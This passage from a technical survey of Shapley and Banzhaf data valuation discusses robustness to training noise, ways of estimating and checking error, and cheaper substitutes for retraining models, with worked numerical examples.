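Their theory replaces arbitrary noise with a specific model, in which the noise in a coalition's score is a product of one random factor per player. A factor has variance a if the player is absent and b if it is present, and the two have covariance c. If c is smaller than both variances, the most robust semivalue, by a criterion based on worst-case entropy, has

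$$w^*=\frac{a-c}{a+b-2c}$$

When a = b, this is the Banzhaf value. When noise is stronger in larger coalitions, b exceeds a and the best w is below 0.5, so the value relies more on small coalitions. Li and Yu describe the model as idealised. Fitting it to real training noise on ten data points gave w = 0.53 for two datasets, close to the ordinary Banzhaf value's 0.5.

On larger datasets the best w varied widely. They tried 21 values of w on 20 datasets, using 400,000 runs per valuation and mostly 1,000 players. The w that gave the most consistent rankings ranged from 0 to 0.85, and it was 0.5, the Banzhaf value, on only one dataset. For detecting wrong labels, w = 0.05 was best on 13 of the 20. Choosing the best w after seeing the results biases the comparison in favor of the weighted family, which includes the Banzhaf value and so can't do worse than it. The wide range of best w still supports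 their conclusion that no single value is best in every setting.

The most consistent rankings were also not always the most useful. On the 2dplanes data, w = 0.8 gave the most consistent rankings, with a correlation of 0.95, but w = 0.05 was best at finding wrong labels. Its F1 score was 0.61, compared with 0.35 for the Banzhaf value and 0.41 for the Shapley value. But its estimates contain about five times as much training noise as those for w = 0.5, because each player is in only one run in twenty. A wrong label probably does more damage in a small training set, which could make up for the extra noise. Kwon and Zou favoured small coalitions in Beta Shapley for a similar reason, that contributions to large ones are easily lost in noise.

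### Other kinds of robustness

Recent comparisons often favour the Banzhaf value, but most of them test disturbances other than the training seed. *On the Impact of the Utility in Semivalue-based Data Valuation* (Tamine, Vono and colleagues, 2025) compares the rankings of the data when performance is measured by accuracy and by F1 score. The Banzhaf ranking changed least on seven of eight datasets. On the Titanic data, the rank correlation (Kendall's tau) between the two rankings was 0.94 for the Banzhaf value and −0.19 for the Shapley value. On the eighth dataset, Pol, the Banzhaf ranking changed most, with a correlation of 0.40 against 0.67.

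The treatment of tiny coalitions is another source of disagreement. *Semivalue-based data valuation is arbitrary and gameable* notes that the opendataval software by default ignores coalitions of fewer than five data points. With 100 players, this setting affects 5% of the weight in a Shapley value and practically none in a Banzhaf value.

*Efficient Banzhaf-Based Data Valuation for k-Nearest Neighbors Classification* (2026) describes a test that added noisy data points to the training set. The original points' total Shapley value fell by over 25% because the noisy points received nonzero values, while the Banzhaf values were more robust. The Shapley value's efficiency property helps explain the drop, since any value given to the new points must come out of a fixed total. Nearest-neighbour classifiers have no training seed, so the test did not measure the effect of training noise.

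Changing the weights also can't fix a limitation that all semivalues share. In *Is Data Shapley Not Better than Random in Data Selection?*, Tian, Fan and colleagues (2026) examine why training on the highest-valued examples sometimes works no better than training on random ones. A valuation condenses 2ⁿ utilities into n numbers, so games with different best subsets can have identical values. For example, two near-duplicates may both rank highly, although the second adds little once the first is included. They propose valuing the training data separately for each validation item and combining the results non-linearly, so that examples covering different items complement each other.

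### When the Shapley and Banzhaf values disagree

Tamine and colleagues observe in their work on preference data that a data value is defined relative to both a utility and a choice of weights. A developer who changes the weights to reduce noise may therefore get a more stable estimate of a different quantity. Suppose that, among 100 sources, one adds 0.05 to any coalition of up to nine others and nothing to larger ones, while another adds 0.004 to every coalition. The Shapley value ranks the first source higher, at 0.005 against 0.004. The first source's Banzhaf value is practically zero, so the Banzhaf ranking is the reverse, and more training would not make the two rankings agree.

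The loss of efficiency also matters for payments. If a source adds value in proportion to 1/(k + 1) when it joins k others, the Banzhaf values of 100 sources add up to only 39% of the total gain. Rescaling them restores the total, but each source's share then depends on the others' values, so the rescaled values are no longer linear in the utility.

The choice matters most for behaviours that need a lot of data. Suppose a model becomes dangerous only if it trains on at least 80 of 100 interchangeable sources. The Shapley value gives each source an equal share, 0.01. The Banzhaf value gives each less than one billionth, because random coalitions almost never contain 80 sources. A developer using maximum sample reuse would almost certainly see no dangerous models, and would conclude from every valuation that no source had any effect. With w = 0.8, each source's value would be about 0.10, but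 to choose that w the developer would have to know roughly how much data the behaviour needs.

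## How can the error be measured when the true values are unknown?

With 100 data sources, nobody can train enough models to find the true Shapley values, so a developer has to judge the error from the same runs that produced the estimates. Repeating the valuation could give different values because it samples different coalitions, trains with different seeds, scores the models on different test items, or uses a fresh draw of data. A confidence interval covers only the sources of variation included in its calculation.

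### Intervals from the runs already made

Permutation sampling has the simplest standard error. Each of the T sampled orders gives a player one contribution, so the standard error of the player's estimated value is the standard deviation of those contributions divided by √T. If every training run uses a fresh seed, the standard deviation includes training noise, and the resulting confidence interval accounts for variation from both the sampled coalitions and the seeds. If all runs share one seed, the interval accounts only for variation from the sampled coalitions.

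With 100 players, 1,000 runs allow T = 10 orders. If a player's contributions have a standard deviation of 0.05 across coalitions and each score has noise of 0.03, the standard error of the player's estimate is about 0.021. With ten values, the t-distribution gives a 95% interval of 2.26 standard errors each way, or ±0.047. Across 100 players, about five of these intervals will exclude the true value. Covering all the players at once with 95% probability requires wider intervals, about 3.5 standard errors each way even with many orders.

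These intervals also assume that the average contribution is roughly normal. Rare, large effects violate that assumption, and they also make a small pilot misleading. If a player has an effect in only 5% of coalitions, a sample of ten random orders will miss it 60% of the time. Without training noise, the estimate and its standard error will then both be zero.

Comparing two players requires accounting for the correlation between their estimates. *Shapley value confidence intervals for attributing variance explained* (2020) derives the joint distribution of the Shapley values of a regression's features and uses it to test the difference between two of them. With sampled orders, one can subtract one player's contribution from the other's within each order and compute the standard error of the mean difference.

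KernelSHAP produces no list of contributions to average, since every value comes out of one regression. The bootstrap gets around this by reusing the trained coalitions:

1. Draw m coalitions at random, with replacement, from the m trained ones.
2. Solve the regression again with their scores.
3. Repeat this 1,000 times or so, and take the standard deviation of each player's values.

This resampling requires no training. Complementary coalitions have to be resampled together, and so do repeated runs on the same coalition, because the method assumes the units it draws are independent. The full-data runs have to be resampled separately, or the calculation will treat v(N) as exact.

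The bootstrap fails when there are few runs. A resample contains about 63% of the original coalitions, so 150 runs yield about 95 distinct ones, fewer than the 99 that a regression with 100 players needs. A delete-a-group jackknife, which Vary and colleagues use for a different statistic, discards less. It divides the coalitions into 20 groups and repeats the calculation with each group left out in turn. The variance estimate is 19/20 times the sum of the squared deviations of the 20 results from their mean.

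There is also a formula. *Shapley Values* gives the large-sample covariance of the KernelSHAP estimates as

$$\operatorname{Cov}(\hat\phi)\approx\frac1m\,J^{-1}QJ^{-1},\qquad J=\mathbb E[xx^{\top}],\quad Q=\mathbb E[r^2xx^{\top}]$$

where x records which players are in a coalition, after allowing for the constraint on the total, and r is the regression's error for that coalition. The proof takes utilities as fixed, but with fresh seeds r contains the training noise too. The paper's four-player test had only 14 coalitions to sample, so even 256 draws repeated each one about 18 times on average. With 100 players and 200 runs, the regression would fit much of the noise, and the standard errors would come out roughly 30% too small. With 1,000 runs the shortfall is about 5%.

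Surrogates based on Gaussian processes provide estimates of their own uncertainty. Pham and colleagues plotted these estimates as a band for five data owners who shared a set of handwritten digits, and the actual Shapley values always lay inside it. They take this as a sign of good calibration. But if the band extends one standard deviation each way, a well-calibrated one should exclude the actual value about a third of the time, so theirs may be too wide, though five owners are too few to tell.

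These intervals do not detect bias. Truncation or an uncorrected surrogate shifts the estimate from every repetition in the same direction, so an interval can be narrow and still miss the true value.

### Reporting the two errors separately

Training a second model on some of the coalitions is enough to separate the variance into sampling error and noise. The paired scores give an estimate of σ², as before. In permutation sampling, noise contributes 2σ²/T to the variance of a player's estimate. In a regression, each estimate is a weighted sum of the scores with known weights b, so noise contributes σ² times the sum of the squared weights. The rest of the variance is sampling error.

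In the example with ten orders, the total standard error was 0.021. If 50 extra runs give an estimate of 0.03 for σ, the noise component is 0.013 and the sampling component is 0.016, because the squares of the components add up to the square of the total. With ten orders, the estimate of one player's variance has a relative standard error of about 47%, so it helps to average the variances over all players before subtracting the noise variance. The pairs should include small, medium and large coalitions, in case the noise varies with size.

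The spread between repeats of the whole valuation combines the two errors. In a three-player example, Jia and Pei value two fresh draws of the players' data, using two orders for each. The variances between the two valuations are 0.125, 1.125 and 2.000, but they point out that such figures include error from sampling only a few orders. Estimating that error from the spread between orders within each valuation gives 0.625, 0.625 and 0.25. Subtracting it leaves −0.5, 0.5 and 1.75, so the choice of orders could explain all of the first player's variation. The same subtraction works if the repeats differ in their seeds.

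### Other test items and other data

To cover the choice of test items, one can keep every model's result on each item. By linearity, a player's value is the average of its values for the individual items, so its standard error is their standard deviation divided by the square root of the number of items. If that standard deviation is 0.05 over 1,000 items, the standard error is 0.0016, about half of an average value of 0.003. (It also picks up the part of the training noise that differs between items.)

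Error from the random draw of the dataset matters when the other examples will change, for instance when a buyer prices an example for use with data not yet supplied. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Uncertainty Quantification of Data Shapley via Statistical Inference*, treat the other n − 1 examples as independent draws from one distribution. An example's mean contribution to coalitions of size k is then the average of one function over all size-k subsets of a random sample. This average is a *U-statistic*, of infinite order if k grows with the sample size. The data Shapley value is the average of n such U-statistics, one for each coalition size from 0 to n − 1.

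Their 95% interval is

$$\hat\phi\pm1.96\sqrt{\frac{1}{(n-1)K^2}\sum_{k=1}^{K-1}k^2\zeta_k}$$

where K is the number of coalition sizes in the average. The term ζₖ measures how much the expected contribution at size k depends on any single other example. One of their two ways of estimating it, Pick-and-Freeze, belongs to a family of methods that keep one input, redraw the rest, and take the covariance between the two results. Independent training seeds would not bias that covariance.

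The theory fits retraining poorly. It treats utility as deterministic and assumes far more than n sampled coalitions at every size, so that the sampling error disappears. It also averages only over coalition sizes below n^γ, with γ between 1/3 and 1/2, which is at most about the first 32 sizes for 1,000 examples. If contributions fall with coalition size k as 1/(k + 1), that average is about 17 times the Shapley value.

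Two of the conditions are also hard to reconcile. One requires contributions to shrink at least as fast as 1/(k + 1), and the other requires ζₖ to stay above a fixed positive constant. But ζₖ is a variance of averaged contributions, so it has to shrink along with them.

Xu, Zhu and Shao (2024) warn in *On variance estimation of random forests with Infinite-order U-statistics* that the usual variance estimates, which keep only the leading term, tend to be biased when the subsets are large relative to the sample. Half of the weight in a Shapley value falls on such subsets. Among related papers, *Approximating High-Dimensional Infinite-Order U-Statistics* (Song, Chen and Kato, 2019) comes closest to the retraining setting. It analyses bootstrap methods for functions that can be random, as the score of a training run is.

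When the players are features, *Efficient nonparametric statistical inference on population feature importance using Shapley values* (2020) splits the error into a part from the data and a part from sampling subsets of features. The subset-sampling error becomes negligible if the number of sampled subsets grows faster than the number of observations. *Inference on Variable Importance for Treatment Effect Heterogeneity* (2025) sums over every subset, so it has no subset-sampling error. Its bootstrap resamples the observations without refitting the functions.

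| Interval | Coalitions | Seeds | Test items | Draw of the data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spread across orders, or bootstrap over coalitions, with fresh seeds | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| The same, with one fixed seed | Yes | No | No | No |
| Resampling the test items | No | No | Yes | No |
| U-statistic interval | No | No | No | Yes |

An investigator who wants to know which source harms models trained on an existing dataset needs the first row, and perhaps the third. The dataset is fixed, so including variation in the dataset would make the interval too wide for this question.

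### The linear datamodeling score

One can also check estimates by using them to predict. The *linear datamodeling score*, a standard measure for data attribution methods, works as follows:

1. Draw M random subsets of the training data, all of the same size, usually half of it.
2. Train R models on each subset with different seeds, and average their outputs on a test item.
3. Predict each subset's output from the attribution scores. With Shapley estimates, this means adding up the members' values.
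4. Compute the rank correlation between predictions and outputs across the subsets, and average it over the test items.

Training noise lowers the score. It leaves the covariance between predictions and outputs unchanged in expectation, because the noise has nothing to do with the predictions, but it adds σ²/R to the variance of the outputs. If λ is the noise-to-signal ratio and ρ the correlation with expected outputs, Vary and colleagues show that an ordinary (Pearson) correlation comes out as

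$$\rho_R=\frac{\rho}{\sqrt{1+\lambda/R}}$$

The table gives the score that a perfect predictor would get at the ratios they measured.

| Task | λ | 1 seed | 5 seeds | 20 seeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, small image classifier | 3.43 | 0.48 | 0.77 | 0.92 |
| QNLI question answering, BERT | 0.19 | 0.92 | 0.98 | 1.00 |
| WikiText-2, GPT-2 | 0.39 | 0.85 | 0.96 | 0.99 |

A score of 0.75 with the customary five seeds is therefore nearly perfect on CIFAR-10 and mediocre on QNLI.

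The correction needs only two seeds per subset. It averages the variance between seeds to estimate σ², subtracts σ²/R from the variance of the averaged outputs, and uses the remaining variance to recompute the correlation. Vary and colleagues then convert the result to a rank correlation, assuming that predictions and outputs are jointly normal.

The correction was tested on retrained models covering 300 subsets and 40 seeds for CIFAR-10, and 400 subsets and 20 seeds for each language task. With two seeds per subset, it reproduced the usual five-seed score as accurately as before with 2 to 5 times fewer retrainings. On CIFAR-10, two seeds with the correction left less bias than 20 seeds without it. Using few subsets also biases rank correlations. After correcting for this bias, results from 32 subsets were as accurate as those from 96.

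Training each coalition with several seeds helps when estimating a correlation, although one seed per coalition is best for estimating an average. Noise cancels out in an average over many runs, but it doesn't cancel in the denominator of a correlation because it is squared there.

With N runs in total and no correction, the error is of order √(R/N) + λ/R. The best R then grows as the cube root of N, and halving the error takes eight times as many runs. With the correction, R can stay at 2, and halving the error takes four times as many runs. This argument requires only a good estimate of σ², so if the noise is similar across subsets, repeating only some of them should be enough.

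### High scores and wrong values

A good linear datamodeling score is weak evidence that any player's value has the right sign. All the subsets have the same size, so adding 0.01 to each of 100 values raises every prediction by 0.50 without changing the correlation. A harmful source's value would then change from −0.005 to 0.005, making the source appear helpful. Multiplying every value by ten doesn't change the score either.

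The test also covers only one coalition size. A source that matters only in small coalitions can have a large Shapley value and no effect on any half-size subset, so even exact Shapley values may score poorly.

Errors on the few players that matter most may barely lower the score. Suppose utility is additive, 99 ordinary sources have values with a standard deviation of 0.01, and one harmful source lies 0.03 below their average. An estimator that gets the 99 exactly right but assigns the harmful source their average value still reaches a correlation of 0.96. Averaging over test items can also hide failures on rare behaviours. If a behaviour appears in 20 of 2,000 items and the method scores zero on those, an average score of 0.50 drops only to 0.495.

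The held-out runs allow a more sensitive test of a single player whose estimate is in doubt. The test averages the observed score minus the predicted score over the subsets that contain the player, and compares this with the same average over the subsets that don't. With 100 subsets and prediction errors of 0.03, the comparison has a standard error of about 0.006, which is small enough to detect the missing 0.03. It still tests only coalitions that contain half the players.

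### Guarantees for each player

*Probably Approximate Shapley Fairness with Applications in Machine Learning* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2022) relaxes three of the properties that justify the Shapley value, because estimates break them. Two identical examples, for instance, usually get different estimates. Each player is allowed a tolerance of ε₁|φᵢ| + ε₂, where φᵢ is the player's true value. A player with a value of zero must get an estimate within ε₂ of zero. Two players with equal values must get estimates that differ by no more than their combined tolerances. If one player always adds at least as much as another, and sometimes more, its estimate must not fall below the other's by more than their combined tolerances. Estimates are (ε₁, ε₂, δ)-Shapley fair if all three conditions hold at once with probability at least 1 − δ.

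The guarantee rests on each player's *fidelity score*:

$$f_i=\frac{(|\phi_i|+\varepsilon_2/\varepsilon_1)^2}{\operatorname{Var}(\hat\phi_i)}$$

By Chebyshev's inequality, the probability that player i's error exceeds its tolerance is at most 1/(ε₁²fᵢ). If f is the lowest score of any player, then n/(ε₁²f) is a valid δ. Unlike an ℓ2 bound, this guarantee can't hide a large error on one small source.

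This can require many training runs. Suppose each of 100 sources has a value of 0.003, with ε₁ = 0.5, ε₂ = 0.0005 and δ = 0.05, so each estimate may be off by up to 0.002. The lowest fidelity score must then be at least 8,000. If contributions have a standard deviation of 0.05, reaching that score takes 1.25 million orders, or 125 million training runs. About 7,600 orders would be enough if the errors are roughly normal.

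The budget grows quadratically with the number of players, n, whether the estimates are independent or players share orders. Zhou and colleagues describe the budget for independent estimates as linear, but the remaining factor in their bound also grows with n. In this example, independence lowers the required score only from 8,000 to about 7,800 and gives up the saving from shared runs.

Their algorithm always samples next for the player with the lowest fidelity score, and it learns which coalition sizes to favour. To test it, they duplicated 50 training examples, so that both members of each pair had equal values by symmetry. With logistic regression, fewer pairs exceeded the tolerance than under existing methods, whose lowest fidelity scores stayed near zero. Adding duplicates is a useful check for any estimator because it requires no true values, though the copies change the game being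 estimated.

Learning the sizes can make the ranking worse. In a test with ten data providers, permutation sampling misordered 1.8 of the 45 pairs on average. The best version of the new algorithm misordered 0.6, and the version that relied entirely on what it had learned misordered 5.4. Each method used 1,300 sampled contributions, while computing the exact values would have required evaluating only 1,023 coalitions.

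### Stopping when the rankings look stable

A ranking that stops changing as runs are added may still be wrong, because successive rankings share most of their data and so agree whether or not they are right. Suppose all players have the same true value and their contributions vary equally, so that any ranking is due to chance. The estimates after 90 orders and after 100 orders still have a correlation of √0.9, or about 0.95, so the rankings look almost settled.

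Stopping as soon as a 95% interval excludes zero raises the false positive rate above 5%. If a source's true value is zero and a developer checks its interval after each of ten equal batches, at least one of the ten intervals will exclude zero about 19% of the time. Fixing the budget in advance avoids this, as does requiring about 2.6 standard errors at every check instead of 1.96.

Stopping once the values change by less than a fixed amount is no safer when there are many players, because the values shrink as players are added. For very large numbers of sources, Tamine and colleagues derive an approximation that can serve as an outside reference. It predicts a source's value from its share of the data and from how its data differ from everyone else's in ways that affect utility. In simulations with 50 to 3,500 sources, three estimators moved closer to this reference as the number of sources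 grew. But the simulations used a known population, and the reference's relative error shrinks only as 1/log n, so it can reveal only large mistakes.

A more informative check is to split the runs into two independent halves, with different coalitions and different seeds, and correlate the two sets of values. In the example where every ranking is pure chance, that correlation is about zero. If the halves have a correlation of c and no shared bias, the values estimated from all the runs have a correlation of about √(2c/(1 + c)) with the true values. For c = 0.5, that is 0.82. Like the linear datamodeling score, this correlation describes the players as a group, so assessing a single suspect source still requires an interval for that source's value.

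## What do cheaper substitutes for retraining estimate?

Precisely estimating the value of one suspect source can take thousands of full-size training runs. Developers who can't do that many use substitutes that change the model, the training run, the coalitions or the players. Each substitute estimates something slightly different from the Shapley value for expected utility, and extra compute doesn't remove the difference.

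| Substitute | Training it needs | What it estimates |
|---|---|---|
| Small proxy model | As many runs, each much smaller | Contributions to the small model |
| In-Run Data Shapley | One run | Effects at each step of that run |
| Nearest-neighbour Shapley | None, given existing features | Contributions to a nearest-neighbour classifier |
| Local Shapley | One run per distinct subset of nearby points | Contributions when distant points are ignored |
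| Model arithmetic | One run per source | Contributions when training takes one source at a time |
| DU-Shapley | About 2n runs per source | Contributions to random mixtures of the other sources' data |

### Smaller models

Let v be the expected utility of the full-size model and w that of a small *proxy model* trained on the same coalitions. As with a fitted surrogate, linearity gives, for any constant b,

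$$\phi(v)=b\,\phi(w)+\phi(v-bw)$$

If v always equals bw plus a constant, the last term is zero, and the proxy gives every player the right sign and rank if b is positive. If v does not have this form, the last term is the proxy's bias.

Khaddaj, Engstrom and Mądry (2025), in *Small-to-Large Generalization*, trained language models of several sizes on ten data distributions and compared their losses on six test sets. A model with 57 million parameters used 175 times less compute than the 760-million-parameter reference, yet the two models' losses were highly correlated across the ten distributions. (For the same comparison, an appendix lists the small model as having 80 million parameters and using 85 times less compute.) With 370 times less compute than the reference, the correlation stayed high on four test sets but was weaker on SQuAD and TriviaQA, which both test question answering.

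They also computed attribution scores other than Shapley values from small image classifiers and used these scores to predict the largest classifier's outputs. On ImageNet, the linear datamodeling score fell only from 0.21 to 0.19, even for proxies 1,000 times smaller. Because 0.21 is already low, the small drop doesn't show that attributions from the proxies predict those outputs well.

Decisions between similar datasets are harder. In *DataDecide*, Magnusson, Tai and colleagues (2025) trained models on 25 text corpora and found that ranking the corpora with 150-million-parameter models correctly predicted about 80% of pairwise comparisons at one billion parameters, leaving about 60 of the 300 pairs in the wrong order. Some of these pairs may be nearly tied, since accuracy at one billion parameters varied between seeds with a standard deviation of up to two percentage points. For several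 benchmarks, the probability a small model gave to the correct answer predicted the larger models' ranking better than its accuracy did. A developer studying a rare harmful behaviour could similarly measure the probability of the harmful answer instead of counting how often it appears.

A proxy's ranking of datasets also depends on its training settings. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025) found in *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?* that slightly increasing the learning rate reversed the ranking of two versions of a corpus. They propose training the proxy with a learning rate at least 30 times lower than usual. Across 23 datasets, this raised the rank correlation between a 125-million-parameter proxy and individually tuned one-billion-parameter models above 0.95.

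They explain the result with a single training step. The change in validation loss after that step has a part proportional to the learning rate and a part proportional to its square, and a tiny learning rate makes the squared part negligible. But the squared part also contains the interactions between training examples. A proxy trained with such a learning rate may therefore rank whole datasets well and still overvalue sources that duplicate one another.

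These studies all compare whole corpora, but a marginal contribution compares coalitions that differ by only one player, so the same proxy error matters more. A proxy also fails if only the large model can show the behaviour, because the small model then has the same utility for every coalition and every Shapley value is zero. When a proxy does work and uses 1/175 of the compute of a full-size run, the compute for 1,000 full-size runs is enough for 175,000 proxy runs, which cuts the standard error by a factor of 13 if the noise is similar.

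### One training run

In-Run Data Shapley treats each training step as a separate game. The players are the examples in that step's batch, and the utility of a subset is how much validation loss would have dropped if only that subset had updated the weights. By linearity, an example's value for the whole run is the sum of its values over the steps that used it.

Wang, Mittal and colleagues avoid trying every subset by approximating the loss with its slope and curvature. Example z then gets

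$$\phi_z\approx\sum_{t:\,z\in B_t}\Big[\eta_t\,g_{\text{val}}\cdot g_z-\frac{\eta_t^2}{2}\,g_z^{\top}H\sum_{j\in B_t}g_j\Big]$$

where B is the batch at step t, η is the learning rate, g is the gradient of the loss on an example, and H is the matrix of second derivatives of the validation loss. The first term is large when training on z moves the weights in a direction that also helps the validation item. The second adjusts for overlap with the rest of the batch.

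Suppose η is 0.1, the dot product of the two gradients is 0.5, and g⊤Hg is 2. An example alone in its batch gets 0.05 − 0.01 = 0.04. If the batch also contains an exact copy, each gets 0.05 − 0.02 = 0.03.

The dot products need almost no extra computation. In a linear layer, an example's gradient is the product of its input and the error signal at the output, both of which ordinary training already computes. The dot product of two gradients is therefore the dot product of the inputs times the dot product of the error signals. In tests on GPT-2, using only the first term took about as long as ordinary training and estimated each step's change in loss with a relative error generally below 10%. Including the second term doubled the training time and reduced the error to below 4%.

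Besides these single-step errors, the method differs from retraining in a larger way. At step 1,000, it estimates what would happen if an example were missing from that step only. The starting weights still come from 999 steps of training with that example in the dataset. If an early example teaches the model something that makes later examples useful, the later examples get the credit. The values describe how one run reached its final loss and don't predict the result of a new run without the example.

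The values are deterministic once the training run is fixed, which Wang, Mittal and colleagues count as an advantage over retraining. But as with any fixed seed, repeatable values may still be wrong as estimates of the Shapley values for expected utility. The method also needs the validation items before training begins, so investigating a behaviour discovered after release would require saved checkpoints and a further approximation.

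The values can still be useful for cleaning data. Wang, Mittal and colleagues found negative values for about 16% of the texts in a sample of the Pile, a large text collection. After they removed the negatively valued texts and retrained the model, it reached a test loss of 3.75 in about 25% fewer steps.

The formula assumes plain gradient descent, but most language models train with Adam, which rescales each update using past gradients. *In-Run Data Shapley for Adam Optimizer* (Ding, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) derives a version for Adam that keeps about 95% of normal training speed. Within one Adam run, the Adam version's scores correlated above 0.99 with the actual effects of single updates, compared with 0.84 for the original formula.

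They also estimated retraining-based values under both optimizers and found a correlation of only 0.058, which they take as evidence that data values depend on the optimizer. Noise could explain much of the disagreement, because they used truncated Monte Carlo, and permutation-sampling estimates on CIFAR-10 agreed about as poorly between seeds under a single optimizer. Comparing two independent Adam valuations would show how much comes from noise.

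### Nearest neighbours and local coalitions

A nearest-neighbour classifier labels an item by looking at the K training points most similar to it, so it needs no training and its Shapley values have an exact formula. Jia, Wu and colleagues (2019), in *Scalability vs. Utility*, use the share of the K neighbours with the correct label as the utility. Sort the n training points from nearest to farthest, and let cᵢ be 1 if point i has the correct label and 0 otherwise. Then

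$$\phi_n=\frac{c_n}{n},\qquad \phi_i=\phi_{i+1}+\frac{c_i-c_{i+1}}{K}\cdot\frac{\min(K,i)}{i}$$

For example, if K = 1 and only the nearest of three points has a wrong label, the farthest and middle points each get 1/3, and the nearest gets 1/3 − 1 = −2/3. Sorting takes about n log n operations for each test item, and the values have no sampling error or training noise.

To apply the nearest-neighbour method to a neural network, Jia, Wu and colleagues measure similarity with features from a pre-trained model. The pre-training data must exclude the points being valued, because otherwise the features would depend on them. The method matched existing ones on tasks such as finding wrong labels and was often orders of magnitude faster. Its values can still be inaccurate for the network, because a nearest-neighbour classifier can't reproduce a harmful behaviour that a network learns by combining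 dissimilar examples.

Local Shapley keeps the original learning algorithm but restricts the coalitions. For each test item, Yang and colleagues choose a *support set* of training points that can affect the prediction, such as those in the same leaf of a decision tree. Points outside the set get a value of zero. If each outside point u can change a player's marginal contribution by at most ℓ(u), the error in that player's value is at most half the sum of ℓ(u) over all outside points, because each outside point joins before the player in half of all orders.

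A support set of ten points has 1,023 non-empty subsets, however large the dataset. The method trains one model on each distinct subset and reuses it for every test item whose support set contains that subset. If two support sets share six points, they share 63 subsets, and the number of models to train falls only from 2,046 to 1,983. If they share nine, it falls to 1,535, so exact reuse saves much only when support sets overlap heavily.

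A support set that is too small can make a harmful point look harmless. In the three-point example, restricting the set to the nearest point changes that point's value from −2/3 to 0, because the correctly labelled points it displaces are no longer in the game. With the two nearest points, the value is −1/2. Yang and colleagues tested models with a clear local structure, such as decision trees and kernel classifiers, but in a language model every example updates shared weights, so no small set is guaranteed to contain all the relevant data.

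### Adding up fine-tuned models

For language models trained on preference data, Tamine, Sakhi and colleagues fine-tune the base model once on each source and combine the results arithmetically. If π₀(y) is the probability the base model gives to answer y, and πᵢ(y) is the probability after training on source i, the score of y for coalition S is

$$\log\pi_0(y)+\sum_{i\in S}\big[\log\pi_i(y)-\log\pi_0(y)\big]$$

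For each prompt, the coalition's answer is the highest-scoring one in a fixed list. The coalition's utility is the average reward-model grade of its answers across prompts. With nine sources, this method requires nine training runs instead of 511. The utilities of all 512 coalitions still have to be computed, but without further training.

The formula is exact if training uses one source at a time, takes the latest model as the reference for the next source, and reaches the optimum at every stage. Mixing the sources in one run can give a different result. For example, under the formula two identical sources shift the scores twice as far as one, but at the optimum of a pooled run they would have the same effect as one.

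Tamine, Sakhi and colleagues checked the formula on four base models by training on coalitions of three, six and nine sources in sequence. They measured how far the formula's preferences between answers differed from the trained models' preferences, and compared this with the difference between runs that varied only in seed. The formula's error was at most twice the difference between seeds.

Errors of that size can still matter, because a systematic error in the formula doesn't average out. Noise in one source's model also enters the score of every coalition containing that source, so evaluating more coalitions doesn't reduce it. The method also only chooses among prepared answers, so it can't detect a harmful response that isn't on the list.

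### Fewer players

Grouping examples into sources reduces the number of players and makes each value larger. Suppose 10,000 examples raise accuracy by 0.30, and we can value them individually or as 20 sources of 500. The table shows how many runs are needed to bring the standard error due to training noise down to a tenth of the average value, if the noise in each run has a standard deviation of 0.01.

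| | 10,000 examples | 20 sources |
|---|---|---|
| Average value | 0.00003 | 0.015 |
| Runs for one random order | 10,000 | 20 |
| Runs for exact values, one seed each | A number with 3,011 digits | 1,048,575 |
| Permutation sampling | 222 billion | 1,800 |
| KernelSHAP | 217 million | 300 |

Most of the saving comes from the average value being 500 times larger, which alone cuts the number of runs by a factor of 250,000. But a source's value doesn't show which of its 500 examples caused it.

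A source's value also need not equal the sum of its examples' values. *DU-Shapley* (Garrido-Lucero, Heymann and colleagues) gives an example in which utility is 1 if the data include both x₁ and x₂, and 0 otherwise. One source holds x₁, another holds x₂, and a third holds two copies of x₂. When we value whole sources, the second and third each get 1/6 because they are equally useful. If we instead value the four points separately and add up the values within each source, the second gets 1/12 and the third gets 1/6.

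DU-Shapley replaces coalitions with random mixtures. To value source i, it draws a random sample from the other sources' pooled data for each k from 0 to n − 1, with as many examples as k average sources would hold. It trains one model on each sample and another on the sample plus source i's data, then averages the n differences in utility. Valuing all the sources takes about 780 training runs when there are 20 of them. The noise variance in each value is about 11 times that of KernelSHAP with the same number of runs, because DU-Shapley doesn't reuse trained models across sources.

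The mixtures also introduce a bias unless utility depends only on the amount of data, because a real coalition contains all or none of each source, while a random mixture contains a little of every source. Suppose the model can learn the same harmful response from a few examples from either of two of the 20 sources, and the response raises the harm rate by 0.10. Each of the two sources has a Shapley value of 0.05. In DU-Shapley, almost every mixture already contains some of the other source's examples, so each source gets credit only at k = 0, for a value of 0.005.

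The asymptotic analysis by Tamine, Vono and colleagues replaces the coalitions with a formula. For a source with nᵢ examples, where the average source has n̄, the leading term is

$$\phi_i\approx\frac{n_i}{\bar n}\,c_i\,\frac{1}{n}\Big(1+\frac12+\dots+\frac1{n-1}\Big)$$

To a first approximation, cᵢ measures how much utility would change if the overall data mix moved towards source i. Adding the source to k others moves the mix by about nᵢ/(kn̄), and averaging this over k gives the sum in brackets. If there are 20 sources and source i is twice the average size with cᵢ = 0.05, the formula gives 0.018.

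The theory assumes that utility depends only on the mix of data, so doubling every source would not change utility. It also compares each source with the population as a whole, so it can't detect when two sources duplicate each other.

### When is a biased estimate better?

Suppose a substitute has bias b and standard error s, and an unbiased estimator has variance V/m after m full-size runs. The substitute has the lower expected squared error when

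$$b^2+s^2<\frac{V}{m}$$

In the earlier example with 100 sources and an average value of 0.001, KernelSHAP needed about 4,100 runs for a standard error of 0.0005, which makes V about 0.001. A proxy with a bias of 0.001 and negligible sampling error is therefore more accurate than KernelSHAP with fewer than about 1,000 runs, or permutation sampling with fewer than about 260,000. Halving the bias would quadruple both thresholds. But a bias of 0.001 is as large as the average value, so even when the proxy is more accurate, it may get the sign of a typical source's value wrong. Only differences in bias between players affect their ranking.

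A small number of real training runs can measure the bias for a suspect player:

1. Draw a random order and take the coalition of players who come before the suspect.
2. Train full-size models on that coalition with and without the suspect, using fresh seeds.
3. Compute the same difference with the substitute, and subtract it from the real one.
4. Repeat for K orders and average the results.

The average gap between the real and substitute contributions estimates the real value minus the substitute's value. With K orders, its standard error is √((r² + 2σ²)/K), where r is the gap's standard deviation across coalitions. If r is 0.01 and σ is 0.008, 50 orders take 100 runs and give a standard error of 0.0021. Without the substitute, the same runs give 0.0073 if contributions have a standard deviation of 0.05.

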